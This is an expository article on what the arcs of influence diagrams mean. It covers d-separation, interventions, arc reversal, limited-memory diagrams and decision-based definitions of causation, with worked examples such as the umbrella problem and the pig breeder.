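# What the arcs of an influence diagram mean: information, causal effect and value

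## Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the choices someone has to make, the uncertain facts that bear on those choices, and the value that person places on the result. The arrows between nodes are called arcs. Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute devised the format in the 1970s, and statisticians and computer scientists later took it up.

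The meaning of an arc in an influence diagram depends on the nodes it connects. An arc into a decision shows what the decision maker knows when choosing. An arc out of a decision points to something the choice may change, and an arc into a value node shows what the decision maker's utility depends on. Whether any of these arcs also represents cause and effect is disputed. This matters in practice because a person who mistakes a correlation for a cause will misjudge what a choice can achieve.

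### Bayesian networks

An influence diagram without decision and value nodes is a Bayesian network, and most of the vocabulary of influence diagrams comes from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph and a probability distribution. "Directed" means that every arc points one way, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arc runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are the nodes reachable from A by following the arrows.

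Each node stands for an uncertain variable and carries a table with the probability of each of its values, given every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs, as Geiger, Verma and Pearl set out in *d-Separation* (2013):

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

One can write any joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends on all the variables before it in some order. The network leaves out the earlier variables that make no difference, so a node without parents contributes its unconditional probability. The network's information is therefore in its missing arcs, each of which asserts an independence. An arc that is present allows for a dependence but does not guarantee one. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a contestant who wins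 a prize if two coins match. Both coins have arcs to the prize, yet if the coins are fair, seeing one of them does not change the chance of winning.

A single missing arc can make many pairs of variables independent, and the d-separation test finds these pairs from the graph alone. The test takes two nodes, A and B, and a set L of other nodes whose values are known. It examines every trail between A and B, meaning every route along the arcs, regardless of their direction. L blocks a trail that runs through a member of L at which two arrowheads do not meet. L also blocks a trail that runs through a node M at which two arrowheads do meet (→ M ←), provided that neither M nor any descendant of M is in L. If L blocks every trail, it d-separates A from B, and the two are independent given L. Shachter illustrates the rule for meeting arrowheads with a visitor who starts to sneeze at a friend's house.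 Before the sneeze, having a cold and having a cat allergy are independent. Either could explain the sneeze, so once it occurs, scratches on the furniture, which suggest a cat, make a cold less likely. Geiger and colleagues state that every independence the test finds holds in every distribution that has the product form for that graph, and that no test using only the graph could find more.

### Dependence and cause

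Neither the product formula nor d-separation involves causes. An arc between two chance variables can represent only possible dependence, or it can also represent a cause, meaning that acting on the parent would affect the child.

If arcs express only dependence, the direction of many of them is a matter of convenience. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all express the independence of A and C given B, so a distribution that fits one of them fits the other two. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, gives the general rule that two graphs express the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes and, wherever two unjoined nodes are parents of a third in one graph, they are also its parents in the other. Dawid calls it a "potentially dangerous move" to read an arrow in such a graph as direct causal dependence, because the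 rules for reading the graph do not justify it.

Shachter gives an example of the danger of reading probabilistic arcs as causal. A mission needs a full fuel tank, and a gauge indicates whether the tank is full. The arcs can run from the tank to both the gauge and the mission, or in a chain from the gauge to the tank to the mission. The two graphs are equivalent as statements about probability. If the arcs are read causally, however, only the chain implies that pushing the needle to "full" would fill the tank.

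A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose arcs do stand for causes. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) makes this a matter of definition, and what gives the definition content is a rule for predicting interventions. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it; the notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(x). If someone sets the variables in a set S to the values s, then

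P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(s)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), with the product running only over variables outside S

for every state of affairs that agrees with s, and every other state has probability zero. This is the truncated factorisation, which also goes by the names g-formula and manipulated density, according to *Causal Structure Learning* (2017). One strikes out the tables of the variables that somebody has set and keeps all the other tables as they were.

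Keeping the other variables' probability tables unchanged when someone sets one variable is a substantive assumption. It means that each remaining variable responds to its parents in the same way however the parents got their values. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that data can test the independences behind an ordinary factorisation, but that a factorisation that passes may still fail once someone sets a variable. Confidence that it will hold has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

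### The gene story

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter 2013, dating from 1994) contrasts two beliefs about smoking. If smoking causes lung cancer, people who start to smoke raise their own risk. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, starting to smoke does not change the risk. The gene explanation is false, since smoking does cause lung cancer, but it shows how smoking and cancer could be dependent without one causing the other. Some invented numbers make the example exact.

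Suppose half of a population carries the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.2 and everyone else with probability 0.02. Smoking itself is harmless, so the graph is smoking ← gene → cancer, with no arc between smoking and cancer. Among 1,000 people, we would expect the following:

| Group | People | Cancer cases |
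|---|---|---|
| Gene, smokes | 400 | 80 |
| Gene, does not smoke | 100 | 20 |
| No gene, smokes | 100 | 2 |
| No gene, does not smoke | 400 | 8 |

Of the 500 smokers, 82 have cancer, so P(cancer | smokes) = 0.164. Of the 500 non-smokers, 28 have cancer, so P(cancer | does not smoke) = 0.056. Smoking does not cause cancer in this example. Smokers get cancer almost three times as often because four in five of them carry the gene, compared with one in five non-smokers.

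Now suppose that someone makes everybody smoke. The ordinary product for this graph has the factors P(gene), P(smoking | gene) and P(cancer | gene). The truncated factorisation strikes out P(smoking | gene), and summing over the gene gives

P(cancer | do(smokes)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11.

Making everybody abstain leaves the same two factors, so the result is still 0.11. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defines confounding as this kind of gap, a difference between P(y | t) and P(y | do(t)).

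The predicted effect of an intervention depends on the direction of the arc between smoking and the gene. If the graph is instead smoking → gene → cancer, with its probabilities chosen to match the population above, every figure in the table stays the same. But the factors are now P(smoking), P(gene | smoking) and P(cancer | gene), and an intervention on smoking removes only P(smoking). The predicted risk for a person made to smoke becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164, because this graph treats smoking as a cause of the gene. No amount of data on who carries the gene, who smokes and who gets cancer could distinguish the two graphs.

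Which number to use depends on the question. An insurer who learns that a customer smokes should use 0.164. Someone who wants to know whether taking up smoking would harm them needs the figures for intervention, which are equal to each other. It is less clear what happens to the arc from gene to smoking when smoking is that person's own decision.

### Nodes, arcs and policies

An influence diagram adds decisions and values to the chance variables. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, describes the usual drawing conventions. An oval is a chance node, which represents an uncertain variable that the decision maker does not set directly. A rectangle is a decision node, which represents a variable whose value the decision maker chooses. A diamond is a value node, which represents the decision maker's utility, a number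 that measures how much they want an outcome.

The kind of an arc depends on the node it enters. An arc into a decision node is an information arc, so the decision maker knows the parent's value when choosing. An arc into a chance node is a relevance arc. As in a Bayesian network, it allows for probabilistic dependence, and a missing arc represents a conditional independence. An arc into a value node is a value arc, and utility is a function of the variables these arcs come from. Heckerman and Shachter use the term "relevance arc", while Bielza and colleagues call it a conditional arc and Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, call it a dependency arc.

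This scheme has no separate class for arcs that leave a decision. Such an arc is a relevance arc if it ends at a chance node, a value arc if it ends at a value node, and an information arc if it ends at a later decision. So there is no separate symbol for the effect of a choice on the world, which most people would look for first in a picture of a decision.

All the kinds of arc appear in the oil wildcatter's problem, an old example that Bielza and colleagues use. A prospector decides whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. The test result has two parents, the amount of oil in the ground and the test decision, since there is no result without a test. Information arcs run from the test decision and the test result to the drilling decision. The value node for the cost of testing has the test decision as its parent, and the value node for the proceeds of drilling has the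 drilling decision and the amount of oil as its parents. Diagrams often omit the arc from the test decision to the drilling decision because of the no-forgetting convention, under which a decision maker is assumed to remember all earlier choices and everything that was known when making them.

To calculate with an influence diagram, the modeller supplies a probability table for each chance node and a utility function for each value node. If there are several value nodes, the modeller usually adds their utilities. Decision nodes get no table. In Dawid's example, a person with a headache decides whether to take aspirin. Because the choice is up to that person, it has no probability distribution, but we can still ask how long the headache would probably last under each option. The diagram therefore specifies a distribution for the chance variables given the decisions, but not for the decisions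 themselves.

A policy supplies the table that a decision node lacks. It is a rule that gives a choice, or a probability for each choice, for every combination of values of the decision's parents. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) writes it as π(d | parents of d), the same form as a chance node's table. With a policy, every node except the value nodes has a table, and one can compute with the diagram as with any Bayesian network. The information arcs limit which policies are available, because a policy may respond only to the decision's parents.

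The expected utility of a policy is its average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let ω stand for a possible world, a full list of values for the chance variables and the decisions. For a policy π that never randomises,

EU(π) = Σ P(ω) u(ω),

where the sum runs over the worlds in which every decision is the one that π prescribes, and P(ω) is the product of the entries from the chance nodes' tables. If the policy does randomise, the sum runs over all worlds and each term also includes the probability of the choice. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

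### The umbrella problem

In a standard example from the textbook section *12.3 Sequential Decisions*, an agent decides whether to take an umbrella after hearing the forecast but without knowing the weather. The influence diagram has a relevance arc from the weather to the forecast, an information arc from the forecast to the decision, and value arcs from both the weather and the decision to utility.

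A slightly simpler version than the textbook's has two possible forecasts, wet and dry. The probability of rain is 0.3. The forecast is wet with probability 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.1 if it is not. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 70 in rain and 80 in dry weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 100 in dry weather. (The textbook has three forecasts and a lower utility for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Its best policy comes to 77.0, a figure that turns up below for a different quantity.)

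If the information arc is removed, the agent must choose without hearing the forecast. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the agent should take it.

With the arc restored, there are four deterministic policies, because the agent can make either choice after either forecast. Always taking the umbrella still gives 77, and always leaving it still gives 70. Taking it only after a dry forecast gives 61.6. The best policy is to take it only after a wet forecast.

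| Weather | Forecast | Probability | Choice | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Wet | 0.24 | Take | 70 | 16.8 |
| Rain | Dry | 0.06 | Leave | 0 | 0 |
| No rain | Wet | 0.07 | Take | 80 | 5.6 |
| No rain | Dry | 0.63 | Leave | 100 | 63.0 |

The last column adds up to 85.4, so the information arc is worth 85.4 − 77 = 8.4. All of the gain comes from the dry forecast, the only one that changes what the agent does. On 63 days in 100 the agent avoids carrying an umbrella it doesn't need and gains 20; on 6 days in 100 it gets soaked and loses 70. An information arc is worth zero if no forecast would change the choice, but its value is never negative, because the agent can ignore the forecast. Shachter also measures the value of an observation as the difference between the diagram with the arc and the one without it, and adds a limiting case in which a clairvoyant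 reveals the weather itself. Here that would raise expected utility to 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91, so no information about the weather can be worth more than 91 − 77 = 14 to this agent.

The umbrella decision has an arc to utility but none to the weather. Shachter says of a similar problem, the choice of a holiday activity, that the decision maker has "no ability to change the weather". The umbrella affects how well the agent fares in the rain, but the probability of rain is 0.3 whichever option the agent picks. Under the best policy, it rains on 77% of the days when the agent carries an umbrella and on about 9% of the days when the agent does not, so a neighbour who watches the agent leave the house would find a strong correlation between the umbrella and rain. As with smoking and cancer in the gene story, the association is real and useful for prediction, but it does not mean that leaving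 the umbrella at home would make rain less likely.

The arc from the weather to the forecast is harder to interpret causally. The forecast comes out before the weather it predicts, so the weather can hardly cause it; presumably both depend on an earlier state of the atmosphere that the diagram omits. The calculation still works because it needs only the probabilities. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* (2021), influence diagrams "do not in general have causal semantics". Writers disagree about which arcs, if any, are causal. One reading takes the arcs to express only knowledge and relevance. Another, from Heckerman and Shachter, defines causation by what a decision can change. A third, represented by Dawid's work, treats decisions as interventions on a causal network. Everitt and colleagues take every arc as causal, including the arcs into decisions.

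## The reading without causation: arcs as knowledge and relevance

Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the influence diagram in a 1981 technical report. No journal published the report until 2005, when *Decision Analysis* reprinted it in a special issue. Horvitz explains in *From the Guest Editor* (2005) that decision problems were becoming more complex, and that computers could do the bookkeeping if analysts found a notation that suited both machines and people.

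Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen (2015), in *Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications*, attribute the usual definitions of relevance arcs and information arcs to Howard and Matheson. Neither definition mentions causes, although the word "influence" suggests them. Howard later turned to other words. *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson's 2005 look back at their report, lists Howard's article "Knowledge maps" (1989) and a paper called "From influence to relevance to knowledge" (1990). On the non-causal reading, the arc from the weather to the forecast in the umbrella problem means only that learning about one may change what a person believes about the other.

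### One person's beliefs, options and preferences

In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) describes the influence diagram as a representation of a decision maker's beliefs, alternatives and preferences. It represents one person's view at one time. Shachter makes this explicit by adding a node for the decision maker's background information, on which every probability in the diagram depends. Two people with different information can draw different diagrams of the same situation without either being mistaken.

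In Heckerman's example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that the burglar alarm at his house is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake once set it off, and then hears a report of an earthquake on the radio. He must decide whether to rush home or stay at work for a sales meeting. His diagram has an arc from the alarm to the phone call because the probability of a call may depend on whether the alarm rang. It has no arc from the burglary to the call because Holmes believes that, once he knows whether the alarm rang, a burglary makes a call no more or less likely. The arc and the missing arc both describe what Holmes would believe if he learned something. Heckerman adds that people find it much easier to judge independence in this way than to assign numerical probabilities, which is a practical reason for starting with the graph.

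The case for leaving causes out rests on what a decision maker has to calculate. Suppose someone has the information i and is considering the option d. The expected utility of that option is

EU(d | i) = Σ P(outcome | d, i) × u(outcome, d),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The formula uses the probability of each outcome given each option, and it makes no difference where those probabilities come from. One person may think that the weather somehow produces the forecast, and another that air pressure produces both. If they agree on the probabilities and utilities, they will take the umbrella on the same days.

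The mathematics of influence diagrams does not depend on causation either. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, defined a diagram as a set of conditional independence statements and used that definition to make Howard and Matheson's results rigorous. Smith's proofs use only three properties of conditional independence, so the theorems also hold for other mathematical structures with those properties.

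### Reversing an arc

If an arc expresses only relevance, one should be able to turn it round, since relevance is symmetric. Arc reversal does this. For an arc from A to B, where neither node has other parents, the new probability tables are

P(b) = Σ P(a) P(b | a), summed over the values of A, and

P(a | b) = P(a) P(b | a) / P(b).

The second line is Bayes' rule. The joint distribution of A and B stays the same, because P(b) P(a | b) equals P(a) P(b | a). In Shachter's general procedure, if A and B have other parents, each inherits the other's, and the sum and division are done as before for each combination of the parents' values. An arc from A to B cannot be reversed if a second directed path leads from A to B, because the reversed arc would complete a cycle.

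In the umbrella problem, reversing the arc from the weather to the forecast gives

P(wet forecast) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31,

P(rain | wet forecast) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.774,

P(rain | dry forecast) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.087.

The arc now runs from the forecast to the weather. The agent can use the new tables to work out the expected utility of each choice after each forecast. After a wet forecast, for example, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.774 × 70 + 0.226 × 80 = 72.3.

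| Forecast | Probability of forecast | Probability of rain | Utility of taking | Utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.31 | 0.774 | 72.3 | 22.6 |
| Dry | 0.69 | 0.087 | 79.1 | 91.3 |

As before, the agent should take the umbrella after a wet forecast and leave it after a dry one. The expected utility of this policy is still 0.31 × 72.3 + 0.69 × 91.3 = 85.4. Always taking the umbrella still gives 77, so the forecast is worth the same 8.4.

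This calculation follows Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), whose algorithm solves a diagram by removing its nodes one at a time. After the reversal, averaging over the weather leaves the four utilities in the table. The algorithm then removes the decision by keeping the larger utility in each row and recording which choice produced it. Averaging over the forecast leaves a single number, 85.4. Witte and colleagues report Shachter's proof that some sequence of such steps reduces any diagram of this kind to its value node without changing the maximum expected utility.

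Before this algorithm, analysts solved a diagram by converting it into a decision tree, whose branches follow the order in which the decision maker chooses and learns things. In the umbrella problem, the decision maker hears the forecast, chooses, and then sees the weather. The tree therefore needs the probability of each forecast and the probability of rain given the forecast, which the original diagram does not supply directly. Shachter points out that one must reverse the arc from weather to forecast before drawing the tree. The "backward" arc from forecast to weather is therefore more useful for solving the problem.

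Someone building a diagram can also choose an arc's direction by which probabilities are easier to judge. Holmes might estimate that an earthquake has probability 0.001 and that he would hear a radio report with probability 0.2 if there were one and 0.00002 if there were not. Heckerman reverses the arc and finds that the probability of an earthquake given a report is 0.91. If Holmes found it easier to estimate that probability directly, he could draw the arc from the report to the earthquake. In practice people tend to draw arcs from causes to effects, which Shachter considers the more natural way to build a network. Someone who reads arcs noncausally can accept this as a fact about how people think, because the diagram represents the same beliefs in either case.

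Reversing an arc can make the graph more complicated, as Shachter's example of an HIV test shows. A person's risk behaviour is relevant to whether they have the virus, and the test result depends on the infection and on the type of test. Reversing the arc from infection to result makes risk behaviour a parent of the result and the type of test a parent of the infection, so the graph has two more arcs and larger tables. The arc from the type of test to the infection would be absurd as a causal claim, but it makes sense as a claim about relevance, because how far a positive result should raise the probability of infection depends on how reliable the test is.

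### What an information arc asserts

Information arcs have no probabilities attached because decision nodes have no probability tables. An information arc is a claim about what the agent can observe before deciding, and it can be false. If the forecast comes out after the agent has left the house, a diagram with an arc from the forecast to the umbrella decision overstates the agent's expected utility by 8.4.

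Shachter warns against reading these arcs as a list of what a decision "depends upon". In one sense, a good decision depends on everything in the diagram, including the probability of rain and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, though most of it has no arc into the decision. In another sense, a choice may not depend on the things that do have arcs into it, because the decision maker can ignore them.

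Sometimes the graph alone shows that an observation is not worth having. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, call an information arc nonrequisite if the decision and its other parents d-separate the observation from every value node downstream of the decision. Some best policy then ignores the observation, so deleting the arc loses no utility. Suppose the agent hears the forecast and also hears a neighbour repeat it, perhaps inaccurately. Once the agent knows the forecast, the neighbour's version adds no information about the weather, so the arc from the neighbour's report to the umbrella is nonrequisite. The arc is still correct, since the agent does hear the neighbour.

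### The order of decisions and the no-forgetting assumption

A diagram with several decisions also has to represent what the decision maker knows at each one. Traditional influence diagrams assume that the decisions come in a single order, which is called the regularity assumption. According to Khaled (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, Howard and Matheson called it the single decision maker condition. One person acting alone makes decisions one after another, whereas members of a team may act without knowing what the others have done.

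The other traditional assumption is no-forgetting, which means that the parents of each decision include the previous decision and all of that decision's parents. In Shachter's example, a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, decides whether to have a biopsy and then whether to take a drug with serious side effects. No-forgetting implies an arc from the biopsy decision to the drug decision even if nobody draws it.

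This convention gives a missing information arc a different meaning from a missing relevance arc. A missing arc between chance nodes always represents an independence, but a missing arc from an observation to a later decision may mean that the decision maker lacks the information, or only that the person who drew the diagram left out an arc that no-forgetting implies.

Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the no-forgetting assumption in their limited-memory influence diagrams, where the parents of a decision are exactly the variables that the decision maker knows and takes into account. A missing information arc therefore always means the information is unavailable or unused. They illustrate the difference with a pig breeder who keeps each pig for four months, then sells it for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy or 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests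 the pig and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test detects the disease with probability 0.8 and clears a healthy pig with probability 0.9.

A pig starts out ill with probability 0.1. Without an injection, a healthy pig falls ill by the next month with probability 0.2 and an ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9. An injection lowers these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5. If the breeder never treats the pig, the probability of disease rises from 0.1 to 0.27, then 0.389, then 0.472 at sale, so the expected price is 1,000 − 0.472 × 700, or about 669 kroner.

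A breeder who keeps records has arcs into each decision from all earlier tests and treatments. One who keeps no records has a single arc into each decision, from that month's test. Lauritzen and Nilsson calculated the expected utility of several strategies in kroner:

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Treat every month | 586 |
| Treat at random | 644 |
| Never treat | 669 |
| Treat whenever the current test is positive | 718 |
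| Best strategy without records | 727 |
| Best strategy with records | 729 |

Without records, the best strategy is not to treat the pig in the first month, and to treat it in each later month if that month's test is positive. With records, the breeder should treat in the second month only if both tests have been positive, and in the third month if the latest test is positive or both earlier ones were. Keeping records is worth 2 kroner per pig, which may be less than the paperwork costs.

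Forgetting also makes the problem much smaller. Without records, each decision has four possible deterministic policies, so there are 64 strategies. With records, a strategy must specify a choice for each possible combination of the current test and any earlier tests and treatments. There are 2 combinations at the first decision, 8 at the second and 32 at the third, which gives 2⁴², or more than four trillion, deterministic strategies.

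Lauritzen and Nilsson search for a good strategy by improving one policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Starting from random treatment, they raise the expected utility from 644 to 667 by changing the third month's policy, then to 690 by changing the second month's and to 727 by changing the first month's. In general, this method can stop at a strategy that can't be improved by changing any one policy but could be improved by changing two at once. In a traditional diagram, this cannot happen if one starts with random policies and works back from the last decision, as Madsen and Nilsson explain in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013).

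Limited-memory diagrams are compatible with the noncausal reading because dropping no-forgetting, an assumption about the decision maker's memory, changes only which information is available at each choice. Dropping it also extends the reading from one person to a team with a shared goal, where, as Khaled notes, one agent may not know about another's decisions.

### The causal content that remains

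The noncausal reading is harder to apply to decision nodes. Shachter, who presents relevance arcs in purely probabilistic terms, calls control over a decision "a causal notion", because the decision maker believes that the choice will have some effect on the world.

Bayes' rule cannot reverse an arc that leaves a decision. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.5 if not. Calculating the probability of treatment given recovery requires a prior probability of treatment. If the prior is 0.5, the answer is 0.62; if it is 0.1, the answer is 0.15. This prior is undefined until the patient has a policy for choosing treatment. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore describe the table of a chance node as a family of distributions, one for each setting of the parents, and not necessarily as conditional probabilities in the usual sense.

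Even with a policy in place, reversing the arc from treatment to recovery would change its meaning. The reversed arc would end at a decision, so it would be an information arc, and the diagram would represent a patient who knows whether they will recover before choosing the treatment. Reversing the information arc from the forecast to the umbrella would turn the forecast from an observation into a possible consequence of the choice. Reversing an arc would change the problem if either node is a decision, although it preserves the beliefs that the diagram represents if both are chance nodes.

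The other restriction is that a decision maker cannot observe anything downstream of a decision before making it. In the encephalitis example, an arc from recovery to the drug decision would create a cycle, since the diagram already has a path from the drug decision to recovery. Shachter explains this causally, saying that because the treatment affects recovery, it would make no sense to know about recovery first.

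This restriction exists because the choice of treatment can affect recovery, not merely because recovery comes later. Tomorrow's weather also comes after today's decision to pack an umbrella, yet the diagram allows an arc from the weather to that decision. The arc represents a clairvoyant who reveals the weather in advance, and it gives the umbrella problem its upper limit of 91. No clairvoyant could tell the patient in the same way whether they will recover, because their recovery may depend on what they choose after hearing the answer.

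The graph does not always show this difference. Suppose that in the HIV example the patient chooses which type of test to take. Reversing the arc from infection to result then adds an arc from the patient's decision to the infection, so an arc from the infection to the choice of test would complete a cycle. Yet a clairvoyant could tell the patient about the infection before the choice, because the choice of test does not affect whether the patient is infected. The reversed diagram still gives the right policy, but one also has to know which arcs out of the decision represent effects to know which observations are possible.

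A similar gap affects the probabilities in the expected utility formula. In the gene story, suppose a person deciding whether to smoke entered the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers as P(cancer | option). The diagram would be well-formed, but it would lead to bad advice. A decision analyst can ask for the right numbers without using the word "cause", but the analyst is still asking what the choice would change.

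### Causal language in decision analysis

Shachter and Heckerman recall in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* that causality was long "taboo" in decision analysis, although it offers a natural way to talk with decision makers and experts. They find this ironic, since many concepts of causal reasoning are fundamental to the field, and they credit Judea Pearl with helping to end the taboo.

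In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), Pearl gives a different explanation for the limited success of influence diagrams in research on automated reasoning. He argues that graphical models are useful because they represent probabilities modularly, can be constructed systematically, encode independences explicitly and allow efficient inference. The original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for these features, whereas researchers defined Bayesian networks directly in terms of them, and Bayesian networks became the focus of the field. Smith's rigorous treatment of influence diagrams appeared only in 1989, eight years after the technical report. Pearl's explanation concerns computation, so it does not imply that the lack of a causal reading held influence diagrams back.

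Pearl calls the diagrams' influence on this research "only mild", but another retrospective in the same journal, *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, finds a "substantial impact" on artificial intelligence, some of it indirect. These judgments are partly compatible, because a format can shape how researchers think about decisions without becoming their main subject. Shachter and Heckerman kept using influence diagrams and gave them an explicitly causal meaning. They describe decision analysis as working out which interventions in the world would improve our prospects, "an inherently causal concept".

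## Causation defined by what a decision can change

Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines causes in terms of what could turn out differently if a person with a choice to make chose differently. Researchers who draw causal graphs usually work in the opposite direction, taking the notion of a cause for granted and using it to predict what actions would do. Like the noncausal reading, Heckerman and Shachter's theory describes one decision maker's beliefs, but these now include beliefs about what would have happened under the options not chosen.

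### Acts, states of the world and consequences

The theory's basic terms come from the statistician Leonard Savage. An act is something a person can choose, and a consequence is anything that may happen to them. A state of the world covers every relevant fact that the person does not choose. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the egg is bad, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five, while breaking it into the saucer only leaves a saucer to wash. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so the cook is uncertain about the omelette only because they don't know whether the egg is bad.

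The cook can look at the egg, but in most problems nobody can observe the state of the world. Suppose a smoker decides whether to continue or quit, and the only consequence of interest is lung cancer. There are four possible states: the smoker gets cancer either way, only by continuing, only by quitting, or not at all. A smoker who quits and stays healthy will never find out what would have happened if they had continued. In general, a problem with *a* acts and *c* consequences has at most *cᵃ* states worth distinguishing.

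### Unresponsive variables

Let X(s, d) be the value that a variable X takes in state s if the person chooses act d. X is unresponsive to the decisions if

X(s, d₁) = X(s, d₂)

for every possible state s and every pair of acts d₁ and d₂. If two acts lead to different values of X in even one possible state, X is responsive.

When the person tossing a coin does not know which side a bettor has picked, the coin is unresponsive to the bet because it would land the same way whichever side the bettor chose. Winning is responsive to the bet because, however the coin lands, one choice wins and the other loses. Heckerman (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, points out that people can often judge responsiveness confidently even when they have no idea what the outcome will be. These judgments are as subjective as the rest of the diagram, so Heckerman and Shachter accept that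 two people who disagree about whether smoking causes cancer can both be "correct".

In principle, the variables that can be observed before a choice are exactly those that are unresponsive to it. In the earlier examples, a clairvoyant could therefore reveal the weather or the HIV infection, but not whether a patient will recover.

An unresponsive variable is also probabilistically independent of the decisions, as long as the person chooses without observing anything first. Heckerman and Shachter consider only this case and leave out information arcs. A person who hears the forecast carries an umbrella mostly on rainy days, so the weather and the decision are dependent even though the weather is unresponsive to the umbrella. The converse is false even when the person observes nothing. If the coin is fair, the probability of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so winning is independent of the bet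 but responsive to it.

### Causes with respect to decisions

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not recover. There are four types of patient, according to how they react to advice:

| Type of patient | Takes it if recommended | Takes it if advised against | Possible patterns of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | Either way; never; only if recommended; only if advised against |
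| Defier | No | Yes | Either way; never; only if recommended; only if advised against |
| Always taker | Yes | Yes | Either way; never |
| Never taker | No | No | Either way; never |

The table contains 12 states of the world. There would be 16 if the doctor's advice could also change the recovery of always takers and never takers, for example by reassuring them. Heckerman and Shachter assume that it cannot, so the advice affects recovery only when it changes whether the patient takes the treatment.

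They express this by saying that recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the treatment. In general, X is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y if, for every possible state s and every pair of acts d₁ and d₂,

Y(s, d₁) = Y(s, d₂) implies X(s, d₁) = X(s, d₂).

In other words, the decisions cannot change X without also changing Y. Heckerman and Shachter report that decision makers are comfortable answering questions of this form.

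A set of variables C is a cause of x with respect to the decisions if C does not include x and is a minimal set such that x is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by C. "Minimal" means that removing any variables from C would make the condition fail.

In the medical example, the empty set does not meet the condition, because the recommendation can change whether the patient recovers. Taking the treatment does meet it, and so is a cause of recovery. The recommendation is also a cause by itself, because it is the only decision and recovery cannot change if no decision changes. A variable can therefore have several alternative causes at different points along a chain, although an unresponsive variable has none.

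Suppose that a gene affects both how patients react to advice and how well the treatment works. The gene is not a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation, although most people would call it one. The test for a cause compares different acts in the same state of the world, and the gene is the same under every act. Holding it constant therefore adds nothing to the condition, and minimality excludes it. Heckerman and Shachter prove that any chance variable that belongs to a cause must be responsive to the decisions.

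The gene can become a cause if a decision could alter it. Suppose the doctor can also offer a therapy that changes the gene. If the therapy affects recovery only through the gene, then the gene and taking the treatment are together a cause of recovery. Shachter and Heckerman point out that this is no longer true if the therapy has a side effect on recovery. The therapy could then change recovery while the gene and the treatment taken stayed the same, so the therapy must replace the gene in the cause.

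Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, allow decisions that nobody can carry out, so one can ask whether the gene causes recovery by imagining a therapy that changes it. They also see a practical advantage in leaving such decisions out, because a doctor who cannot change the gene can then use its correlations with other variables without working out which are causal.

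Decisions have no causes in this theory, because they are under the decision maker's control. The definition applies only to chance variables. A pharmacist trying to predict the doctor's recommendation would treat it as a chance variable, and it could then have causes with respect to the pharmacist's decisions.

This also removes the arc from gene to smoking in the gene story when smoking is a person's own choice. Heckerman and Shachter draw smoking as a decision, and the gene is not among its causes. In their diagram, the gene affects lung cancer and the pleasure of smoking, and the decision to smoke affects only the pleasure.

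### The coin bet and the opposite failure

A relevance arc represents possible dependence, not responsiveness. An ordinary influence diagram can therefore lack an arc from a cause to its effect, or have an arc from a variable to something it does not cause.

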